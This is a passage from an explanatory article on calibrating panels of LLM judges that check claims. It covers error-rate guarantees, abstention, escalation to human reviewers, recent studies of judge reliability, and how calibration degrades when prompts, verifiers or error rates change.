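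A guarantee of this kind can hold even when many of the accepted items are worth reviewing. In the batch of 1,000 claims, accepting both the unanimous and the conflicting claims would leave 76.5 errors among 950, or 8.1%. This meets a target of 10% because the many safe verdicts offset the risky ones in the average, yet 35% of the conflicting claims are wrong and each is well worth reviewing. A team can use the guarantee to limit the overall error rate and the cost rule to choose which items to review.

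### Later versions of the guarantee

Several papers from 2026 extend the approach. *SCOPE* also covers choices between two answers and adds a measure of uncertainty designed to counter judges' preference bias. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* trains a better confidence measure for Jung and colleagues' system. It also tests taking GPT-4's confidence at face value and accepting every verdict above 0.85 to get 85% agreement. On two of the four datasets, this missed the target in all 1,000 random splits.

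*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two answers. Its method first produces a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the answer people prefer, then either picks one answer from it or abstains.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes the version closest to checking claims. Without searching, a judge first assesses whether an answer is correct. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. With a maximum error rate of 20%, searching raised one judge's coverage of a set of factual questions from 7% to 82%. With a maximum of 5%, however, no judge accepted more than 21% of the answers in any test, and several accepted almost none.

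The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. But the formal guarantee applies to thresholds chosen in advance, while the main method searches many pairs of thresholds for the pair with the highest coverage. Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version that corrects for this search. They did not include human reviewers, so the results don't show how well people would handle the remaining answers.

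Those remaining items may be hard for people too. In *Trust or Escalate*, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on items the judges decided, compared with 82% on items the judges left undecided.

### A study with two human adjudicators

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of using disagreement to select items for human review. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries for hallucinations (content the source article doesn't support). Each summary already had a label derived from human annotations. If the two models and the label did not all agree, the summary became a candidate for human adjudication.

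In the smaller dataset, QAGS-C, 41 of 235 summaries met this condition, and two adjudicators reviewed them all. In the larger dataset, SummEval, 242 of 1,600 summaries met it, and the adjudicators reviewed the first 100. They first worked independently, then discussed their disagreements. If they still disagreed, the decision went to a majority vote among the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label.

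When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. This suggests that many of the benchmark labels were wrong or debatable, and that human labels used for calibration may need checking too.

The design makes these figures less certain. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the original label and both models' explanations before deciding. They acknowledge in the paper that the explanations could have influenced them. Independent reviewers who saw only the article and the summary might have sided with the models less often.

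The two adjudicators initially agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C summaries and 83% of the SummEval summaries. Most of the final verdicts were "hallucinated", so some of this agreement would be expected by chance. If each adjudicator used that label as often as it appears in the final verdicts, Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.57 for both datasets. A single reviewer's decision on items like these is therefore far from certain.

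Nobody reviewed the summaries on which the models and the label agreed. After adjudication, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96%, but this figure assumes that its verdicts on all 194 unreviewed summaries were correct. If 3% of those verdicts were wrong, its accuracy would be about 94%. Checking even a few dozen of these summaries at random would have helped to test the assumption.

### When the calibration goes out of date

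The error rates from calibration hold only for the panel and the kind of work that produced them. Suppose a panel unanimously passes 80% of sound items and 20% of faulty ones. If 10% of the items are faulty, a unanimous pass is wrong 2.7% of the time. If 40% are faulty, it is wrong 14% of the time, even though the verifiers behave as before. That is above the cut-off of 10%.

Replacing a verifier or changing a prompt can have a similar effect, and adding a fifth verifier changes the vote patterns. After any such change, the team should recalibrate with newly reviewed items. Batch statistics and a fixed reference set can help detect unannounced changes, but the random audit is a more direct test because it measures the error rate among accepted verdicts.

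A change in how often verifiers return "undecidable" is especially easy to misread. The rate may fall because an operator tells them to avoid the option or a developer trains a model to give definite answers. Suppose a new prompt makes the verifiers guess on the 50 mostly undecidable claims in the batch of 1,000. They now agree unanimously on 30 and conflict on 20, and half of each group are wrong.

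| | Undecidable allowed | Undecidable discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to review | 200 | 170 |
| Errors caught | 77.5 | 62.5 |
| Errors among unanimous claims | 24 | 39 |
| Error rate among unanimous claims | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The new prompt lets 15 more errors through, but it looks like an improvement because fewer claims need review and the verifiers agree more often. The undecidable items in the reference set can reveal the change, because a careful verifier should keep returning "undecidable" on them.

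Reviewers' own mistakes can also distort the calibration. Suppose the panel is wrong on 3% of unanimous claims and reviewers misjudge 2% of the claims they check. They will then disagree with the panel on 4.9% of the unanimous claims, and about 40% of those disagreements will be the reviewers' errors. Even if the panel made no mistakes, these reviewers would have only a 0.2% chance of completing 300 checks without a disagreement, so the team would almost certainly fail to show an error rate below 1%.

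Wrong reference labels cause the same problem in published tests. On the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, *JEV-as-a-Judge* counts 397 confident errors by GPT-4.1 but attributes most apparent confident errors there to wrong labels.

A second reviewer should check every case in which the first overturns the panel's unanimous verdict. These cases are few, so this adds little work. These checks won't reveal errors that the first reviewer missed, so the second should also recheck a random sample of the cases in which the first agreed with the panel. Neither reviewer should see the panel's votes or the other's verdict before deciding.
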